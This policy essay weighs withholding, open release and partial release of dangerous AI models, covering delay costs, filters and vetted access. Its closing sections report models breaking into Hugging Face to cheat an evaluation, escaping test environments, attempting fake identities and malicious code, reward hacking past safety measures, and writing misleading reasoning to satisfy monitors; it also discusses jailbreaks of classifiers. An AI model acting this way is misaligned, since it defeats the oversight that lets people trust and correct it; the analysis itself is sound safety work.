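The Stimson Center argues that restricting Mythos may leave people less safe. Mythos finds flaws but does not get the repairs installed, and software owners already struggle to keep up with reported flaws. It cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. Officials who spend that time controlling access may neglect the repairs, and the capability will spread anyway. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

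The forecast was largely accurate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that a Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos 5 in attacks on three simulated computer networks. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 in June, and the Chinese model's weights came out in November.

The claim about neglected repairs has less support. The essay does not show that money or attention spent on restriction would otherwise have gone to defence, and Anthropic's restricted release was meant to give companies time to fix their software. A government can restrict access and pay for repairs at the same time. The essay is still right on the more modest point that a delay protects people only if somebody uses it to strengthen their defences.

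### What would it take to defeat the presumption?

If the burden of proof lies on whoever restricts, they need to know what would count as proof. Kapoor and colleagues offered an answer in 2024 with a six-step method for assessing the marginal risk of open models. They applied it to the automated search for software flaws:

1. *Identify the threat.* The assessor names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and the resources they have. Here they could be lone hackers, small groups or states.
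2. *Describe the existing risk.* Attackers already had automated tools, such as programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it fails.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect a system in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer for this purpose, because a host cannot easily tell a defender's search from an attacker's.
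5. *Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.* Defenders could build language models into their own tools, and some had begun to.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not sharply change the balance.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in that case. Using the same method, they found a considerable marginal risk, and harm already demonstrated, from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but open models let people with no skill produce them, and users could easily get round any built-in restrictions. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could realistically stop the models from spreading.

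When they checked the seven earlier misuse studies against these steps, they found six incomplete. They stressed that these six could not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk to society, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong. The method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot assess dangers that nobody has thought of.

These findings date from February 2024, and the one on software flaws is now the most outdated. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, cites a Google report on criminals who were preparing a mass attack. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to help develop a way to exploit a previously unknown flaw. This is evidence of AI misuse, though not necessarily of an open model. In July 2026 open models still seemed well behind.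 Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported a score of 32.2 per cent for the open Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading US models. By December AISI, using different tests, had found that Kimi K3's successor matched Mythos 5. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reported that the newer model refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42.

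Attackers can therefore download a tool about as good as one that Anthropic reserved for selected defenders a few months earlier. The assumption that defenders will keep better tools now needs evidence. The results make the 2024 conclusion a poor guide to current models, but they cannot be used to predict how many real attacks will follow, because the simulated networks may have been less protected than many real ones and neither model completed the hardest test.

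The evidence on biological weapons has changed less. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people little more of the necessary information than the internet did. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says that AI developers and government institutes now treat an AI-assisted biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, which is a judgement about the future. In autumn 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentioned a revelation that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Claude is a hosted model, so the case supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that closed models are safe.

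Their complaint about method still applies. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison at release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users can later retrain the model.

When the evidence is this incomplete, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. A strict defender of release would publish, since nobody has demonstrated the harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) rejects that inference, because a lack of catastrophic misuse so far does not show that the next, more capable model is safe. It proposes making models more open as developers demonstrate their safety, which puts the burden back on the developer. The defender of release has the better case when society could notice and repair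 the harm, but waiting for proof is much harder to accept when the proof would be a mass killing.

### The exceptions its defenders accept

Howard opposes licences for building models, but he accepts rules for high-risk uses such as medicine. He would require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure and, in some cases, require safety checks first. He would also restrict access to places such as chemical laboratories.

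Kapoor and colleagues support action against models specially adapted to make sexual images of people without their consent. They would consider further measures wherever research shows that the marginal risk is large enough.

The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind, but objects to making such restrictions permanent.

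Konwinski goes furthest, proposing a publicly supported research commons that would give scientists from many institutions enough computing power and access to leading models to work without joining a private company. He takes the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". The commons would end the laboratories' control of research without necessarily giving every capability to everyone.

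Seger and colleagues favor withholding in some cases, but their position is close to these views. They agree that openness has so far done far more good than harm for most software and AI, and they would withhold the weights of only some highly capable models, "at least initially".

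## The case that delay costs lives

Even a temporary restriction makes people wait, and some may die in the meantime. Suppose a new model would help doctors recognise blood poisoning early enough to save 1,200 people a year. If the laboratory withholds it for six months to improve the safeguards, about 600 people will die whom it would have saved. Nobody will know which deaths the model would have prevented, because some patients die of blood poisoning whatever their doctors do. People who make this argument conclude that withholding is not automatically the cautious choice, and that a laboratory has to count the deaths from delay as well as the deaths from misuse.

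The argument applies even to a laboratory that everyone trusts and that plans to release the model eventually, because it does not rely on liberty or on distrust of powerful companies. But it holds only if patients have no good substitute and an earlier release would get them treated sooner.

### Harming people and failing to help them

The laboratory can reply that it poisoned nobody. Most people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several attempts to explain why. Philippa Foot argued that people's right against interference is generally stronger than their right to aid, so it takes more to justify injuring someone than to justify withholding goods or services. Warren Quinn defended this ranking by arguing that if others could rightly injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose,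 his body would in effect belong to the community and not to him.

James Rachels thought the distinction between killing and letting die had no moral weight of its own. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems just as wicked as Smith, although he only let the boy die. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how strong a justification a person needs, and neither man has any. On Quinn's view, a laboratory can withhold a life-saving tool for reasons that would not justify killing the same number of people. It still needs a reason, and if it let patients die merely to raise the price, its conduct could be as bad as killing them.

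Even if only the maker can provide the capability, withholding it is still a failure to help rather than a killing. If only one person can water a plant and she doesn't, she guarantees its death, but she has still allowed it to die. Being the only possible rescuer does remove an excuse, since the laboratory cannot expect anyone else to step in.

Cases in which someone stops a rescue make it hard to distinguish killing from letting die. A woman jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net beneath her. Her enemy pulls it away. He has only removed a protection, yet he seems to have killed her. In another case, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save the people of a poor village. He phones to cancel the gift. He too has stopped a rescue, but he seems only to have let the villagers die.

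Jeff McMahan explains the difference by asking who provided the aid, whether it can continue without that person's further effort, and whether it is already working. A company that switches off its own hosted model is like the man, because it supplied the model and has to keep the computers running. A government that orders the company to switch it off is more like the enemy with the net. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is worse than merely allowing harm when the resources belong to somebody else. On either view, a government needs a stronger reason to block a company that is willing to provide a model than the company needs to hold back its own model.

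The distinction between doing and allowing harm is a weaker reason to withhold a capability than it first appears, because a laboratory that releases one only supplies the means of harm. The laboratory is choosing between deaths it would help make possible and deaths it would fail to prevent. Even if helping to make deaths possible is worse, the difference is probably smaller than the one between killing and letting die, so the number of deaths on each side still matters.

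### What slower drug approval cost

The best-known attempt to measure the harm from such delay comes from medicine. In 1961 and 1962, reports reached the United States that European mothers who had taken the drug thalidomide were giving birth to deformed babies. The alarm helped get the 1962 drug amendments through Congress. Until then, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to reject a new drug as unsafe. The amendments removed the time limit, required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested their drugs.

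The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients had gained from the law. He first estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without it. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that related the yearly number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula never sold before) to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. The equation predicted about 41 a year after 1962, but the actual average was about 16.

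Peltzman tested whether the 25 drugs lost each year would have been useful by looking at how sales of new drugs introduced before 1962 changed as doctors gained experience with them. If companies had been fooling doctors, sales should have fallen once the doctors learned better. After four years, these drugs still had the same share of prescriptions in their categories, at slightly lower relative prices. Peltzman then used demand curves to estimate how much more the missing drugs would have been worth to buyers than they cost. He put the loss at $300 million to $400 million a year, far more than patients saved by not buying ineffective drugs. He compared the law's overall effect to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

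This is a dollar estimate based on what people were willing to pay, not a count of deaths. Retellings soon confused the two. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, described the same $300 million to $400 million as a cost "in terms of sickness and death" that the missing drugs could have prevented.

The estimate also has weaknesses:

- *The cause of the decline.* The equation rests on 15 yearly observations, and it credits the law with the whole gap between prediction and fact. Thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more careful by itself. Peltzman did find that the United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain to about half as many, which suggests a cause specific to America.
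- *The evidence that the drugs worked.* Steady sales show that doctors were satisfied, but many patients recover without treatment and doctors may credit the drug. When Peltzman checked the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful value or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. He judged the money wasted on them too small to change his conclusion.
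- *Disasters and breakthroughs.* Peltzman conceded that his method does not suit unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, which are the ones that matter most here. He reported that a larger study of his, which did consider them, made the law look worse.

Peltzman warned readers not to take his figures too literally. The political scientist David Seidman, who reported that policymakers received such studies very coldly, observed that nobody can know the risks or benefits precisely and that the balance between them depends on values. A later reassessment, *Peltzman Revisited*, found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Those vaccines had gone through large trials first, so the finding supports quick decisions but not skipping the tests. The drug evidence makes it hard to deny that delay can do great harm, but it gives no reliable number of lives lost.

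### Why regulators notice one kind of harm

An official who wants to avoid disgrace has more reason to fear a bad approval than a long delay. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, parents can identify the injured child, doctors can identify the drug, and journalists can find the official who signed the approval. Patients who die because a good drug was delayed die of the illness they already had. Most of them have never heard of the drug, and their families have no reason to blame the FDA.

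Thalidomide shows how strongly visible harm affects politics. Peltzman notes that the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. Congress made the system stricter even though it had largely worked.

Peltzman found a similar caution among hospitals, which often buy drugs through committees. A year after their introduction, drugs launched before 1962 made up 5.6 per cent of hospital sales in their categories, compared with 14 per cent of sales elsewhere. Three years later, the hospitals had nearly caught up. Peltzman suggested that large institutions may have feared a single mistake that would affect many patients and attract publicity, or that their committees may have been slow.

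AI laboratories have some of the same incentives to delay as regulators, since an attack with a released model makes news and a cure that arrives late does not. Unlike regulators, however, laboratories lose sales for every month they wait. Evidence that regulators lean towards delay is therefore a poor guide to which way a company will err.

### Bostrom's two calculations

In two papers published 23 years apart, Bostrom reached very different results about the losses caused by delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered the people who could live if humanity settled other star systems. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

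Bostrom nevertheless concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. An *existential risk* is a danger that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. If the future could last a billion years, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. People can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades, so their effect on risk matters far more.

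His second paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is about AI much more capable than any human. Bostrom rejects the comparison of building it to Russian roulette and prefers risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest model counts only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching at once gives people a longer expected life than never launching when

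(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent.

A laboratory could also wait while researchers make the system safer, so Bostrom next calculates the best delay. People have about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year of waiting. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. Deaths during that year offset about two points of this gain, because dying early forfeits the long life only in the 80 per cent of cases where the launch would have succeeded. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year lowers it by about five points, deaths offset little more than one, and the best delay is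 9.4 years.

Bostrom also finds that the best wait is usually longer if people care less about the distant future, and shorter if life after superintelligence is better as well as longer. In another version of the model, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can study it directly. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. So even this case for speed includes a period of withholding, when waiting improves safety most. Bostrom adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

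The two papers differ mainly because they count different people. In the 2026 example with a 20 per cent risk, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about six months of delay. In 2003 it was worth more than 10 million years, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might come later. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people must balance speed against safety. In a note to the online version of the 2026 paper, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse the view that includes future people but had left it for future work.

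Bostrom's conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption of very long lives. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life to only 60 years, the tolerable risk in the simple choice would fall from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. With the 20 per cent risk, using 60 years in his formula raises the best delay from eight months to almost 11 years. His conclusion therefore does not apply to a laboratory that expects its model to produce some useful medicines but not to end ageing.

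### Replies to the argument from delay

A laboratory often has options between full release and none. If hospitals could use a restricted version of the diagnostic model, only the deaths that version fails to prevent would count against withholding the rest. Other ways of saving lives could also justify a longer delay. Bostrom himself thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that specialised AI or ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, though he gives no probability for such a breakthrough.

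Forecasts of benefit need the same scrutiny as forecasts of harm. Defenders of release ask what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. They should also ask what it adds for patients. A promising molecule still has to pass trials, and then somebody has to manufacture and distribute the drug. For this reason, Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly. If research hospitals already have more candidate drugs than they can test, releasing a drug-design model six months sooner may not cure anybody sooner. But this uncertainty doesn't reduce the expected benefit to zero, and a laboratory that withholds a model because of a rough estimate of attacks cannot dismiss an equally good estimate of cures.

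The most serious objection is that the people who gain may not be the people put at risk. Bostrom's surgical patient can refuse the operation, but the people harmed by a released capability have no such choice about its release. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable, and adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed. This is a fair challenge to healthy people who advise patience, but it assumes that the benefits would reach the poor.

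The people who decide may also have interests that differ from humanity's. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. But older people do not always favor acceleration. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so he has less time than most to wait for longer life. Yet in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

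## The case for partial release

A laboratory that has built a dual-use capability can choose who gets it, what the released version will do, and when each group gets it. Supporters of partial release think a laboratory can often use these choices to give most people most of the benefit while denying attackers the most dangerous uses. They can therefore agree that a laboratory should not help extortionists and also that patients and defenders should not have to wait.

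In *Structured Access* (2022), AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane pointed out that people can use software without owning a copy. AI researchers had until then mostly debated what to publish, such as the code or the weights. Under *structured access*, the developer keeps the system and lets others use it under controlled conditions, much as an archive lets readers consult a manuscript in a supervised room.

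The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying it or working out its design. Shevlane therefore preferred cloud services to software that runs on the user's own machine, where the user can delete a filter. He thought the interfaces and the institutions around them both still needed a lot of work.

### Selected defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), about 150 organisations received the preview.

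The programme created a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders have a capability before the public does. Anthropic says these defenders used it to secure critical software. The window matters even for flaws that already have a patch. Axios reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for a publicly disclosed flaw in the core of Windows in 31 minutes. If attackers had the same model, a company that took a week to install the patch would be vulnerable for nearly all of that week.

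Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses and limits the gravest dangers from its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, states this in a footnote and concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low". Anthropic rated the risk that the model would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as very low but not negligible. It believed the risk from new types would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty.

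These ratings are compatible with the restriction. Besides weapons, they cover AI systems that act against their makers' intentions and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. An attack that shuts a city's hospitals would be a much smaller disaster, but it would still justify making the public wait if defenders could use the time. The case for partial release therefore requires only a serious harm and a way to reduce it with fairly few drawbacks, even if the harm doesn't threaten civilisation.

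The low ratings make it harder to justify withholding the model from everyone, which Anthropic never did. Its staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. For the first time, the company had held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage its systems.

Choosing a few recipients may reduce the risk less than it seems to, because the recipients are organisations and each may give many people access. Suppose one person in a million would misuse the model. If 150 organisations each gave access to one person, the chance that at least one user would misuse it would be about 0.015 per cent. If each gave access to 1,000 employees, the chance would be about 14 per cent. A laboratory that vets only the organisations must either monitor the employees' use itself or rely on the organisations to control their staff.

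### One model in two forms

In June Anthropic also began to limit what Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, would do. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests for possible misuse. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user gets a weaker answer, which is usually more useful than a refusal.

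Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biology, which would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones, since a vaccine researcher does not need help breaking into networks. Matching permissions to the job limits the damage if a vetted user turns out to be dishonest or has a password stolen.

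Anthropic reported that the safeguards diverted requests in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This is a share of sessions, not requests, and it averages over people with very different needs. If biologists accounted for 40 of every 1,000 sessions and every one of those sessions involved a diversion, the overall rate could still be only 4 per cent. This example is plausible because at launch Anthropic diverted most requests related to biology and chemistry.

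Anthropic had a reason for such a broad scope. It tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Without training for the task, the models did better than sophisticated models dedicated to proteins. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

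Even an accurate classifier will mostly block honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 requests about software flaws comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of those requests but also 5 per cent of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 50,000 honest ones, or roughly 500 honest requests for each malicious one.

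There is a good argument for releasing a filtered version to the public and giving vetted users the full model, because vetting provides evidence of purpose that a request alone does not. A laboratory can reasonably use a strict filter if a legitimate user it blocks, such as a hospital engineer, can get the full model through vetting. The argument is much weaker if approval takes months or the engineer cannot qualify.

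The filter also has to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it. Before launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques and aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. The Amazon researchers' bypass, which led to the government's order later that month, suggests that Anthropic was right to aim for this rather than for complete prevention.

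Anthropic has since made its filters less strict. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent, but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 followed in September, and some of its users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. It is unclear from the percentages alone whether most of the blocked biology requests had been harmless, as Anthropic believed, or the company had become willing to accept more risk.

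Anthropic released the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. It handles applications through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Some work remains closed even to approved users. Martin reports that in December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Vetting users would not remove the danger, because an honest researcher's discovery could still expose everyone who relies on the broken system.

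Axios reports that OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its models for cybersecurity only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Because that list includes researchers, a specialist who works alone may have a better chance with OpenAI than with Anthropic, which invites organisations to apply.

OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model. *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, mentions it alongside Mythos as an example of a wider trend. Restricting a specialised model deprives the general public of little, since few people outside biology would want it. Anthropic's biology filters, by contrast, apply to a general-purpose model, so they can interrupt a student's homework or a patient's question about a drug.

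### Removing an ability before release

Diversion and vetting work only while the model stays on a host's computers. A developer that publishes the weights has to build any restriction into the model itself. Training it to refuse is a weak restriction, because users can retrain it. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users weakened a model's safeguards by accident while adapting it. A more ambitious approach is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous skill.

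The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, and said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

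To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Each had to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results along with those of two other open models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
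| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Moonshot's best defence is that the release added little marginal risk, because a rival open model was already slightly better at hacking on Moonshot's own test. But this argument can also justify a steady rise in danger. If each developer stays just below the best open model, a single developer that ignores the rule raises the limit for the others.

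TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were available to download. AISI rated Kimi as comparable to Mythos 5 based on tests in which Kimi completed a full attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These differences mean little with so few attempts, but the cuts evidently did not keep Kimi below the level of Mythos 5.

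Neither set of tests shows how easily somebody could restore what Moonshot removed. The best evidence on durability comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Their resistance lasted more than ten times longer than that of models with protections added after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

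The limits on Kimi's hacking ability may be less durable. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, which already had some hacking ability. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that has never read about a particular virus lacks facts that it cannot easily work out, but a model that understands complex software already has much of what it needs to attack that software. The main obstacle to restoring the skill may be expense, since retraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take a lot of hardware, which would stop a casual criminal but probably not a state.

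### Sharing dangerous data in tiers

A team led by Microsoft researchers used partial release for scientific data instead of a model. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. The team's paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025), tested whether freely available AI software could disguise such proteins from this software. The researchers generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, with altered sequences that might still work in the same way. They did not make any of the variants in a laboratory.

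The screening tools could not reliably detect the variants. The team worked with the makers to repair the tools before publishing, and the repaired tools caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

Other scientists need the variants and the code to check this result, but the same files could help someone get a dangerous order past an unpatched screening tool. The team published the finding and gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, which sorts it into tiers by hazard. Applicants must say who they are and why they want the material. Experts review each request, and approved users sign an agreement before they receive anything.

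The arrangement resembles the security clearance that Miller and Selgelid suggested for dangerous experiments. It also addresses a complaint that Seger and colleagues made about AI laboratories, because the researchers do not choose who may examine their own work. The arrangement gives less control than hosting a model, because an approved scientist who has the files can copy them. IBBIS therefore has to judge applicants well at the start, whereas the host of a model can correct a mistake by closing the account.

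### What partial release costs

Partial release blocks some legitimate work, even outside the fields that the filters target. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, points to a footnote in Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1. The public model scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding test because of the cybersecurity safeguards, although the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

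Frustrated users can also switch to other models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. If they move to an open model without filters, the developer loses legitimate customers, and its safeguards no longer prevent misuse by anyone else who switches.

Hosted access also requires surveillance. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It did so partly because an attacker can spread an attack over many requests that each look harmless. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These are real protections, but a hospital may be unwilling to leave patients' details on another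 company's computers for a month, and the patients have no say in the contract.

In September Anthropic offered businesses an alternative to letting it store everything. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes automated monitoring that runs in the customer's own cloud and inspects requests for signs of misuse. Someone who objects to the inspection itself has a good reason to prefer open weights, which people can run in private.

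Partial release still puts small organisations at a disadvantage. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners because they maintain important software, which favours large companies and well-known projects. A large company can also spare someone to apply and prove that the work is legitimate. Price was another barrier at first, since Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Mythos 5. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it had no clear timeline for opening the model to more vetted users.

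This complaint is weaker in cybersecurity, because when the maker of a popular operating system repairs a flaw, every small clinic that installs the update benefits. Giving the model to the maker may therefore protect more people than giving it to a thousand clinics. But it would not help a clinic whose flaw is in software written only for that clinic.

It is also weaker in biology, where access helps companies develop products as well as protect the public. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. A drug company with that access has a large advantage over an equally trustworthy rival whose application is still pending.

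## The case that the real decision is whether to build

The laboratory that makes a restricted model has an advantage over even its approved customers, because its staff can use the model earlier and can also use models it never releases to any customer.

The arguments for withholding, release and partial release are all about who should get a model that already exists. Some critics think that question comes too late. Even if the model is never released, spies can steal it, it can do damage during testing, and its owner has a power nobody else has. On this view, a laboratory makes its most important choice when it decides whether to train the model.

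A laboratory that trains a model with dangerous capabilities can still study it in isolation before letting staff use it for daily work. Anthropic treated wide internal use of Mythos Preview as a separate decision when it held a 24-hour review.

### Theft

A laboratory has to guard a private model for as long as it keeps the weights. Commey models theft as one of several routes to a substitute, each with a constant rate, so the risk accumulates over time. At an invented theft rate of 0.2 a year, the chance that nobody had stolen the weights after *t* years would be e^(−0.2*t*), which is 82 per cent after one year and 55 per cent after three. The model may be out of date by then, so theft matters most while it is still ahead of what the public has.

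The laboratory can end this risk by deleting the weights, but its staff will still know what they learned by training the model. If the laboratory has announced the results, rivals also know that the effort is worthwhile.

### Harm during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI models, chiefly a research model for internal use, broke into Hugging Face during tests. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) reports that two models broke in to cheat on an evaluation. Hugging Face's investigators reportedly asked hosted models for help, were refused, and turned to an open-weight model. If so, keeping the research model private did not protect Hugging Face, and the safeguards on public models hindered its response.

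Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found models escaping from test environments. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Mythos 5. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations over the summer while they added monitoring and other protections.

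Many of these tests asked models to break into computers, so they are a poor guide to how often the same models would do harm in ordinary office work. But they do show a gap in the case for withholding. Keeping a model from the public stops an extortionist from using it, but in the Hugging Face incident the model took harmful actions while its maker was running it, without misuse by any outsider.

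### What staff at two laboratories fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, described the same worry inside the companies. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain.

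The sources gave two main reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward illegitimately, such as by bypassing a safety measure. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes omit this reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring it.

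Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and outside researchers were debating whether the companies should keep their most advanced models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted training to stop entirely. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes a compromise in which companies sell products for particular kinds of work without giving customers the full power of the model.

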